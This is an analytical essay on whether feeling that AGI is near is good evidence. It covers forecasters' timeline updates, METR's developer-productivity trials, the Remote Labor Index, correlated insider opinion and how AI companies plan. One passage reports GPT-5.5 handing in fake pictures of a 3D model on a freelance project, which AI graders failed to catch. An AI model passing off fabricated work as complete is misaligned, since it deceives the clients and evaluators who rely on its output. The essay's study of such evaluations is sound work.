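Their earlier forecasts don't look like gut feeling slowly catching up either. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had moved the forecast for fully automated coding about three to five years later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and noted that the group had promised to update in both directions. Nor did they adopt the earliest date available in November. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. Their overall judgment was closer to simpler extrapolations, which ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028.

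Mowshowitz still has a point, because anyone who believed two company posts from September could have shortened their timelines before METR said anything. OpenAI reported that the heaviest users of AI among its researchers had gone from about $1,000 of agent use a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. But both posts came out after the August forecast, so they were new evidence too. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate, so it was worth waiting for outsiders who had spent three months inside Anthropic, even with redactions.

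A third possible explanation, besides fresh evidence and late realisation, is that the model was bad. Lifland and colleagues considered several possible faults in it but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. A bad model would be a failure of explicit belief rather than gut feeling. The 4% also came from the model with Kokotajlo's settings, so it isn't necessarily what he would have said if asked informally in August. A record of his informal estimate from that time would help more than anything in the published forecasts.

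*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A date like this can move by three years after only a small change in belief. Imagine a forecaster who thinks superhuman AI will arrive in either 2028 or 2031, and gives 2028 a 45% chance. Her median, the earliest date by which she thinks it is at least 50% likely to have arrived, is 2031. If modest news raises the chance of 2028 to 55%, her median moves to 2028.

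She might even have seen the jump coming. Suppose she had expected a three-in-four chance of news that would take her to 55%, and a one-in-four chance of news that would take her down to 15%:

0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.45

This fully obeys Carlsmith's rule, even though her median was always likely to fall by three years. The rule applies to probabilities, but most published timelines are medians. So the size of Sentinel's change doesn't show whether its forecasters were slow to realise something. Their probabilities for particular years, before and after the change, would be much better evidence.

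Patel (2026) describes changing his own mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he says, he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away at most, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He attributes the change to three months of debating people and watching AI get better at mathematics. In 2023, he recalls, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

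Some of this was certainly news, since few people in January 2026 would have given high odds to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. But Patel could have made much of his argument earlier. He points out that AI companies don't need beautiful theories, only methods that work, so AI that is good at grinding through well-defined problems should be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A friend of his at an AI company thinks people could have invented it two years sooner by combining existing ideas. The transformer dates from 2017, so Patel could have used this example in January. Perhaps he didn't because he hadn't yet seen AI grind through problems so well.

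So late realisation probably explains more of Patel's change than of the AI Futures Project's, though the realisation may have been mostly intellectual. He also still holds some of his old views. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that he spent the past year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness, and he still thinks it naive to suppose that something like GPT-6 could do all white-collar work. A person carried away by a feeling would be less likely to make that distinction. But he didn't publish a probability for the mathematical results beforehand, and he is recalling what he would "probably" have said. He had good reason to move a long way if he would have given the Millennium Prize result 5%, but if he would have given it 50%, he should have moved in the spring.

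### Errors in the same direction

If late realisation is common, forecasts should repeatedly underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found roughly this pattern. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic.

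Over other periods, the errors look less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had expected too little on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, but too much on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, where their median forecast was 88% and the actual result was 81%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025. Progress that year was faster than the historical average but well short of that pace, and he updated his timelines accordingly.

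Even a long run of errors in one direction can come from sensible reasoning. When a trend speeds up, nobody can tell at first whether the change will last. A careful forecaster attributes the first fast year partly to luck, does the same to a somewhat lesser degree in the second, and underestimates the trend both times. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that economists have discussed a similar pattern in financial markets' forecasts of interest rates. The forecasts look foolish afterwards because by then everyone knows which way the trend went.

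Forecasters could settle much of this by writing down two more numbers before METR's next report: how likely they think it is that the report will find, for example, a threefold speed-up, and how likely they would then think AGI is by 2028. If METR does find that speed-up and they change their forecasts by much more than they said they would, the evidence is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Three reasons to distrust the correction

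People may have good reason to resist an argument on gut feeling. Clever arguments have led many people into cults, pyramid schemes and bad investments, and sometimes the only protection is a vague sense that something is off. Carlsmith warns that people who want others to ignore their gut are sometimes trying to get past an important defence, and he asks his readers to be warier than usual of what he is telling them.

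He replies that calm is informative only if the gut would have reacted had the claim been true. Everyone feels fairly calm about death, for example, even though everyone dies. In Grace's words, "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world". She compares AI to the Second World War as it would have looked in 1935, when it was abstract only because it hadn't happened yet.

Suppose a woman gives AGI within three years a 60% chance and notices that she feels calm. If she would feel calm 90% of the time when AGI was that near and 95% of the time when it wasn't, she should lower her estimate only to 59%. If her feelings were a better indicator, and she would feel calm only 30% of the time when AGI was near and 90% when it wasn't, she should lower it to 33%. The known reasons why feeling lags behind argument suggest that most people are closer to the first case. But those reasons apply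 to true and false claims alike, so they explain why someone might feel nothing about AGI even if it is coming, without giving her any extra reason to think that it is.

The second reason is that people can be worse judges up close. A woman with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate now, because she also knows that her fear won't be evidence about the plane. Under Carlsmith's bet, her case looks the same as that of someone who is about to learn something important. He accepts this and calls it a judgment call, but he generally trusts his future self more about AI, since that self will have seen more. He also thinks some things take realisation as well as belief. A journalist may have an accurate count of the casualties in a war, but Carlsmith would trust the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty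 means.

Carlsmith's soldier analogy works best for his own subject, how much to worry, because a soldier is a better guide to how terrible a war is than to who will win it. Predicting when AGI will arrive is more like predicting the winner, and being close up can distort that judgment as well as inform it. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra recalls that after a few weeks of steady news about AI proving obscure theorems, she decided that events had clearly refuted her January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. When she checked, the evidence was more ambiguous than she had assumed. Mowshowitz, who had scolded people for updating late, also worried in November that some were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

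Third, if alarm at a new model is evidence that one should have worried earlier, then feeling unimpressed by one is evidence that one should have worried less. Carlsmith explicitly accepts this, saying that if he one day meets AGI and it doesn't seem frightening, he will take that as a sign that he is missing something now.

Carlsmith finds this harder to apply than to state. He also suspects that people stay calm about new AI partly because they meet it in ordinary surroundings, where a feat that sounded terrifying in the abstract is less so. That may be true, but it makes it tempting to treat all alarm as insight and dismiss all calm as habit. Carlsmith once overheard a worried researcher say that experience could make him more concerned, but only theoretical arguments could make him less so. Carlsmith rightly objected that this is "not how it works". The fair test is to decide before using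 a model which reaction would raise one's estimate and which would lower it.

### What it cost one person

The rule about averages concerns credences and doesn't require anyone to feel anything. If the woman who puts the chance of disaster at 18% realises that she would put it at 50% after meeting a scary-smart model, she can raise her estimate to 42%, adjust her plans, and be as cheerful as before. Probability theory doesn't determine how upset she should be about a 42% chance of disaster, or how excited about a 60% chance of AGI. Carlsmith also hopes people will be as scared beforehand as they are when the model arrives. That part of his advice needs a practical defence, and somebody who had tried it soon objected.

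The post *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good. Carlsmith addresses its author as Nathan. About six months before writing it, Nathan had realised on a gut level that he was going to die, probably well before he would wish to. His intellectual beliefs about powerful AI and the risk of extinction had also become gut beliefs. He became depressed and thought less clearly. His motivation to work dropped sharply, and he cared less about helping others and more about preserving himself. He got worse at judging which causes mattered most, deferred his exams, expected a lower degree mark, and ran his university's effective altruism group badly.

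It did lead him to examine his beliefs about AI much more closely and engage deeply with some philosophical questions. He thought his opinions on AI safety had improved, but that the gain was fairly small and not worth what it took.

Nathan was careful not to generalise. He had a history of ruminative OCD, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which people can't stop going over distressing thoughts, and he advised others with the condition, almost without exception, not to try this with unpleasant beliefs. Other difficulties in his life had probably made him more vulnerable to depression. He had always been very good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. He had also begun to feel his own mortality at the same time as the danger from AI, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from his feelings about AI. Someone who looks forward to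 AGI might feel strongly that it is approaching without any of these effects.

Carlsmith replied that he was sorry, that how to handle gut feelings well in practice is a separate question from what they are worth as evidence, and that both questions deserve attention. He had similarly warned in the essay that making horrible things vivid isn't always productive and that the right approach varies from person to person.

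Nathan agreed that ideally one would get both right, but his experience suggests that they are hard to separate. He later wrote that, overall, feeling his beliefs had made him worse at forming true ones. If alarm makes a person depressed and muddled, her estimates may suffer along with her work, and then the correction fails even by Carlsmith's own standard. Another commenter knew several people whose mental health had suffered similarly and didn't know what to recommend, because it seemed bad to tell people to stay detached from their beliefs but also bad to be fully in touch with them.

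Nathan also thought social pressure made things worse. Some circles that discuss AI admire people who are in touch with their emotions, so refusing to engage with a feeling can lower a person's status. He thought some people were better off a little detached, and he had decided not to think about animal welfare on a gut level either. He suggested that people who can act on a belief about AI without feeling it consider leaving it that way, though he wasn't asking anyone to change the belief itself.

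The researcher who thought AGI was more likely than not within three years, and then started a five-year project, may be Nathan's opposite. If she never thought about her estimate while planning the project, she has more to gain from feeling it than he did. She could also try an easier remedy first, by putting the estimate on the first page of the project plan and working out what she would do if AGI arrived by year three.

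## Is the feeling good evidence of what AI can do?

Carlsmith's advice to take next year's alarm into account now assumes that people can judge a new model fairly well once they have used it. If they can't, following the advice just means misjudging AI a year earlier.

### Developers who felt faster

In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. One of them, who wrote about the trial on domenic.me, worked on an attempt to build most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

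Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. If they could, they were allowed to use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with two of Anthropic's Claude models. The developers did 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and reported how long they had spent on each.

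The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact the jobs took 19% longer with AI. The researchers had also described the study to experts in economics and machine learning, some of whom worked at frontier developers, and asked them to predict the result. For a job that takes an hour without AI, the answers work out like this:

| | Time with AI |
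|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Still, doing the work barely changed the developers' minds. One reason may be that nobody did the same job twice, so a developer who had just fixed a bug with AI could only guess how long it would have taken without it. People who use AI at work are nearly always in the same position.

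The trial measured whether AI saved time, which isn't quite the same as what AI could do. A model that lacks an expert's knowledge of a million-line codebase might write a good piece of code in a minute and still slow her down, because she has to check it against the rest. So the developers may have rightly been impressed by the model and misjudged only how much it helped them. The setting also mattered, since only 44% of them had used Cursor before and their projects had unusually high standards.

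The result is also out of date. In August 2025 METR started a second experiment with better tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the following February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though the pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed.

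Enthusiasm for AI had made its effects harder to measure. The refusals are some evidence that the tools had become useful, since people were turning down money, but they aren't proof. Developers in the first trial were also convinced that AI was saving them time. One participant in the second said that working without AI was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People may prefer working with AI because it takes less effort, even when it isn't faster.

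Developers seem to have some sense of which tasks AI speeds up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second experiment and found a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. The developers were better at identifying these tasks than at estimating how large the speed-up would be.

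By the spring of 2026, technical workers were reporting much larger gains. In METR's survey of 349 of them, the median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR illustrates the difference with a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but doesn't matter much to the project. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

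### What insiders can see

Staff at frontier AI companies have better evidence for their impressions than the developers in the trial had. They use models months before the public does, and they see internal trends and failed experiments. If they say that something has changed, an outsider with access only to the previous model can't easily contradict them.

METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best outside check on this so far. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They also reviewed internal data on staffing, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, though METR didn't have unrestricted access to the models.

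The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

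Some well-informed outsiders learned a lot from the METR report. Tom Davidson, who has studied whether AI could speed up its own development, wrote that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized" (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*). If someone so well informed had underestimated AI, people at Anthropic probably did know something that the public evidence hadn't made clear.

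But much of what they knew was numbers. An employee who has seen benchmark scores months before they are published may feel that AI is about to improve sharply because of those scores, not because she has better instincts than anyone else. Inside access also didn't settle what the evidence meant. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to put it together.

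Companies also do not always exaggerate. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version, where it put the central estimate just under two and called that more likely too high than too low, but also said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company may want to round such a number up to impress investors, but it also has a reason to round down when its own safety policy sets a threshold at two.

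### Launch-week enthusiasm and paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how first impressions of a model compare with its performance on real jobs. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) ("The big ranking of AI at work"), a Chinese report on the index, the 240 projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis, and the typical one took a professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

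When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and Montti (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 "Feels Next Level"*, reported early enthusiasm for it, particularly for sustained coding and analysis. In July it scored 16.1% on the index, almost twice the next model's score. (American export controls cut the evaluation short after 218 projects, but Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.) In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

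The enthusiasts were right that Fable 5 was much better than its rivals. Anyone who concluded that it could replace a freelancer was wrong, since it failed more than four projects in five. Four months later, that conclusion would have seemed merely premature. This doesn't show foresight, because when a technology is improving very quickly, people who overrate the current version often describe next year's version by accident.

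The opposite mistake was just as easy to make. In October 2025, a designer who learned that the best AI failed 97.5% of freelance projects could reasonably have felt that her job was safe for a long time. The result was accurate, but it didn't show how fast the score would change.

Casual use can also make a model seem worse than it is. In the July evaluation, a second AI inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project. Few people trying a new model in a chat window do anything like this, so most don't see what it can do with more time and money.

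The Center for AI Safety, which helped develop the index, also tried replacing the human graders with AI ones. The AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 by nearly three times and Claude Opus 4.8 by about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 had handed in fake pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model and checking its shape. People make the same mistake when they judge an AI's work by how it looks. The human graders also rely on impressions, but theirs are better because they open the files and compare the work with a professional's version.

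Even the models that top the benchmarks can disappoint people who check their work. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and held them to the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, the best model scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) tested six newer and older models, including the two that led Epoch's own capabilities index, and found that none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

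### How many opinions is a thousand employees?

If a thousand people at an AI company say they feel AGI coming, that is weaker evidence than if a thousand independent observers said so, because the employees use the same unreleased model, read the same internal posts and eat lunch together. They also chose to work at a company whose purpose is to build AGI, and people who thought the idea was nonsense presumably did not apply.

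Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much this matters. Suppose *n* people each estimate when AGI will arrive, and that their errors are about equally large. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if everyone makes exactly the same mistake. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

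*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ is 0.3, ten employees provide as much evidence as 2.7 independent people, and a thousand provide as much as 3.3, so asking the other 990 adds little. Nobody has measured ρ at an AI company, but even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the thousand to the equivalent of about ten independent people.

Agreement from people outside the company isn't always good evidence either. In METR's first trial, developers, economists and machine-learning experts all wrongly predicted that AI would save a good deal of time. They had different jobs and incentives, but they had presumably all read the same impressive benchmark results and heard the same stories about AI writing code.

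Employees of AI companies also have a common financial incentive to believe in the technology. They usually own shares, and by November 2026 Anthropic had gone public in what Newsroom America calls a "blockbuster" listing. An engineer whose house depends on the share price may be sincere when she calls the new model astonishing, but she may have spent more time on the demonstrations that went well.

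A person can feel the AGI strongly and still think it might take twenty years, as Ilya Sutskever shows. He led the chant at OpenAI's party. In November 2025, Patel asked him how long it would take to build a system that could learn as well as a human and then become superhuman. He said "I think like 5 to 20" years, which means between 2030 and 2045. He expected the leading companies' approach to stall at some point, although he thought they could still earn enormous revenues from it. He also said that powerful AI would change the world.

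Sutskever also had a stake, but it gave him the opposite incentive. He was running Safe Superintelligence, which had been raising money at a valuation of $32 billion and was betting on a different technical approach. Investors would have had much less reason to back it if the established companies' methods were about to produce AGI. His estimate was still more independent of OpenAI's than a current employee's would have been.

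Sutskever also defended a kind of trust in feeling. He told Patel that a researcher needs a "top-down belief" about how things must work, because it "sustains you when the experiments contradict you". A failed experiment may only mean there is a bug in the code. This is good advice for deciding whether to keep working on an idea, and Sutskever has been right about some very important ones. But it is risky when judging how close AGI is, because a believer can explain away every disappointing model as the result of a bug.

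### Two critics, a year later

Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist who had covered AI for more than a decade, argued in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) that belief in AGI worked like a conspiracy theory, though he didn't deny that researchers were getting remarkable results. In his view, the idea was flexible enough to survive failed predictions, offered a kind of salvation, and divided people into insiders who could see the truth and outsiders who couldn't. Researchers talked to him as if they knew something he didn't, but none of them could tell him what it was.

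His main example of a failed prediction was GPT-5, which disappointed many enthusiasts in the summer of 2025. He complained that they merely moved their dates back instead of concluding that AGI was unattainable. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking about technology, told him about a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others decided that every death had been a suicide.

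In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, James O'Sullivan focused on who profits from belief in AGI. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued that companies manufacture a sense that superintelligence is inevitable. In his account, investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments hold back from regulating. He noted that people have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century. He thought a forecast of "five to 20 years", the range Sutskever had given the month before, was near enough to justify huge investments now and far enough away to put off any reckoning.

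The parts of both essays that depended on AI failing to deliver have aged badly. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told Heaven that "we really don't have any evidence" that AGI was coming. That was a strong claim even in 2025, and it is plainly wrong after a year in which the best score on real freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% and AI solved famous problems in mathematics. AI could still stall before it matches people at most work, but there is now a lot of evidence that it is getting closer.

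The comparison with the immortals is also weak, because the immortals never revised their beliefs. People who move their dates later after a disappointing model are responding to evidence, and in November 2026 several prominent forecasters moved theirs earlier after METR's report. Some of these forecasters now expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027. O'Sullivan's sliding window no longer fits them, because it will be clear fairly soon if they are wrong.

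Heaven also objected that intelligence isn't a quantity that companies can simply increase, since a brilliant person may be hopeless at the piano. He was partly right, since Epoch's tests suggest that models can lead the benchmarks and still fall short as employees. But the same general models got better at mathematics, programming and freelance work in the same year, which is unlikely unless there is some general ability to improve.

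Critics still complain that "AGI" is vague, and AI's success has arguably made the problem worse. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", told Heaven that he hadn't had an especially clear definition in mind and had thought of it more as a field of study. Tech Policy Press notes that a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it much more precisely, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. When AI couldn't do much, a vague definition mostly spared people from admitting failure, but now it also lets a company announce an "AGI era" without saying what would make that claim true.

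The complaint about interests also still holds. An executive at an AI company told Heaven's magazine that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. If it were further off, the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm that pays extremely well, and if it were nearly here, there would be no point in joining. Better models don't remove that incentive. An executive's excitement is therefore very little evidence to outsiders, because he would have sounded excited whatever his company had built. The incentive doesn't cast the same doubt on the Remote Labor Index, where graders reject most of what the companies' models produce.

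O'Sullivan argued that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". His point is mainly about power, so it doesn't depend on how good the models are. Whether a few companies get to decide how to build AI would hardly have mattered if AI had flopped, and it matters more the better AI works.

O'Sullivan says that the prophecy of AGI fulfils itself, because money and talent flow to the companies, leaving other kinds of AI research short of both. But if belief in AGI attracts money for chips, and more chips make better models, then the belief helps to make itself true, whereas believing in UFOs doesn't make them more likely to appear. So even if the excitement began as salesmanship, explaining where it came from doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. O'Sullivan can accept this, since his argument was that society could have chosen differently.

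### When being impressed adds something

Benchmarks already measure many of the things that impress people about a new model. Suppose someone reads that a model has the highest coding score ever, then tries it on a programming puzzle and is amazed. She has mostly learned the same fact twice, so she would be double-counting if she shortened her timeline once for the score and again for the puzzle. A launch demonstration is even weaker evidence, because the company chose what to show.

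Impressions are more useful where good benchmarks are scarce. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, and METR's attempts to test judgment rely partly on people rating the results. In one of its tests, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An experienced philosophy editor could probably tell within a few days whether a new model had improved at this, long before anyone published a benchmark. Her judgment would be more reliable if she compared the new model's comments with an old one's without knowing which was which.

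Who is impressed also matters. A colleague who has been amazed by every model since 2022 gives no new information by being amazed again. Davidson's surprise was more informative because he had followed the subject closely and expected less.

The researcher who saw a model solve a two-week problem in one afternoon also had good evidence. She knew how hard the problem was and could check the answer. Because the problem was her own, it probably wasn't on any benchmark. But she told everyone in the office, and if ten colleagues came away feeling that AGI was near, their feelings were all based on the same solved problem.

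Her amazement is also weak evidence of what comes next, because she can't measure a rate of improvement from one model on one afternoon. She would need to know when earlier models had failed at similar problems. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, began this kind of record in February 2026, when he tried to get AI to do his own job. It failed at every task he gave it, and he predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. By October the best models were scoring 65% on Epoch's larger collection of staff tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and scoring had changed, but anyone can keep a list of tasks that AI can't yet do for them and retry it every few months.

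## How does felt belief change what AI companies plan and build?

Belief in AGI has plainly affected what AI companies build, but it seems to have had much less effect on how they prepare for AGI. In both cases it is hard to show that felt belief was the cause. A company's leaders might make the same decision because they feel that AGI is coming, because they have reasoned that it probably is, or because customers and investors would reward them even if it never came. It helps to ask what they would have done if they had never heard of AGI.

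### The turn to scaling

OpenAI had no products to sell in 2017, but by Pachocki's account its researchers had found that several projects kept improving as they used more computing power. These included work on robots, AIs that learned by playing against themselves, and a network trained to model language. The language network, a forerunner of the GPT models, was the most important in retrospect. OpenAI "deeply internalized" the lesson, so it sought far more computing power than it had originally planned and increasingly concentrated its research on a few directions that could use it.

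Commercial interest is a poor explanation for this decision, because there were no customers to please. If anything, the decision led to the commercial interest, since OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 largely to raise money for computing.

Explicit belief explains the narrowing of OpenAI's research rather well, because the researchers had results from several projects that supported the same conclusion. The word "internalized" suggests more than explicit belief, and narrowing the research presumably meant telling able scientists that OpenAI wouldn't pursue their ideas. But the researchers had internalized a belief about how to make progress. Pachocki still spent a night in 2023 taking in that machines smarter than him were coming, so a company can reorganise itself around a method for building AGI before its scientists have felt much about AGI itself. He is also remembering a bet that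 succeeded, and research groups that were just as convinced of something else in 2017 have less reason to write about it.

Anthropic's founders made a similar bet with even less of a business plan. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed, according to Contrary Research. He has said the group shared two ideas, that more computing power makes models more capable and that it alone won't give them good values. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," he says in Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. People rarely leave a leading laboratory for a company with no revenue plan unless they believe in something, although researchers with their record could expect to interest investors.

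Kahn also reports that Anthropic's reputation for safety now helps it win business customers, so a decision that required a sacrifice in 2021 might be good marketing today. The early decisions at both companies are therefore better evidence of belief than most later ones, because nobody could be sure at the time that acting on the belief would be profitable.

### Putting AI research ahead of mathematics

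Pachocki explains OpenAI's current priorities much as he explains the turn to scaling. He writes that the company focuses on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research. It could make its models better at mathematics by focusing on that, but it doesn't, "because of the urgency we feel" about recursive self-improvement and about getting AI to do alignment research.

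The sacrifice may have been small, because OpenAI's models were evidently getting very good at mathematics anyway. Two days after he published the essay, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

Any company would like to stay at the frontier, whether or not it expects AGI soon, but a short timeline makes falling behind much worse. A company that expected AGI in 2060 could lose a year in 2026 and still catch up, whereas one that expects AI to be driving its own development within a few years may think that whoever is behind at that point will stay behind. Pachocki's urgency therefore probably comes from both competition and belief. Despite this urgency, he says he doesn't think the field should collectively choose to greatly accelerate this research.

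His main argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is less circular for someone who is sure that rivals will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does. But if every frontier developer is sure of this about the others, they will all hurry and so make the belief true.

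In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI also announced that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company has reached the first goal by its own measurements. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean AI that can do clearly specified research jobs for people, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. The automated researcher would choose more of its own questions and need less supervision.

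Dated targets are good evidence of explicit belief because a company can miss them in public, but they are weaker evidence when the company also judges whether it has met them. Over the previous six months, OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. These results could still fit a claim of intern-level ability, since human interns also need help and don't usually plan a laboratory's research.

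OpenAI's researchers had changed their habits. According to the same post, by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, less than a tenth as much as the heaviest users. Kahn takes the gap to mean that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. But $600 a day is about $138,000 over 230 working days, so even the median researcher was using a lot of AI. OpenAI also counts some people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure as "researchers", so part of the gap may come from differences in their jobs.

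People use AI tools heavily because the tools are useful today, so a researcher's usage is a poor guide to how strongly she feels that advanced AI is near. Someone who runs ten agents at once may never have thought about what AI could do by 2028.

Much of OpenAI's pace also seems not to depend on beliefs about AGI. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. During the following week, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number running it on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the reinforcement learning chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers had other experiments waiting, and idle chips are expensive. Anyone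 at the company who wants chips to prepare for AGI has to compete with those other uses.

### A bunker and a fifth of the chips

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever told his scientists that OpenAI would definitely build a bunker before releasing AGI, according to *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), which draws on Karen Hao's book. This is probably the most vivid plan for AGI's arrival that anyone at a frontier developer has described. Sutskever reasoned that governments everywhere would want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection, and he assured the scientists that entering the bunker would be optional. One researcher who was there told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture."

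Sutskever considered whether colleagues would have to enter the bunker. He didn't need to do that to estimate the probability of AGI, so he seems to have pictured the day it arrives. But Hetzner and Ivanova mention no site or budget for the bunker, whereas Henry, the safety researcher with the tent and air filters, spent his own money on a shelter. Sutskever's remark is good evidence of what one very influential scientist expected, but almost no evidence that OpenAI as a company was planning for that day.

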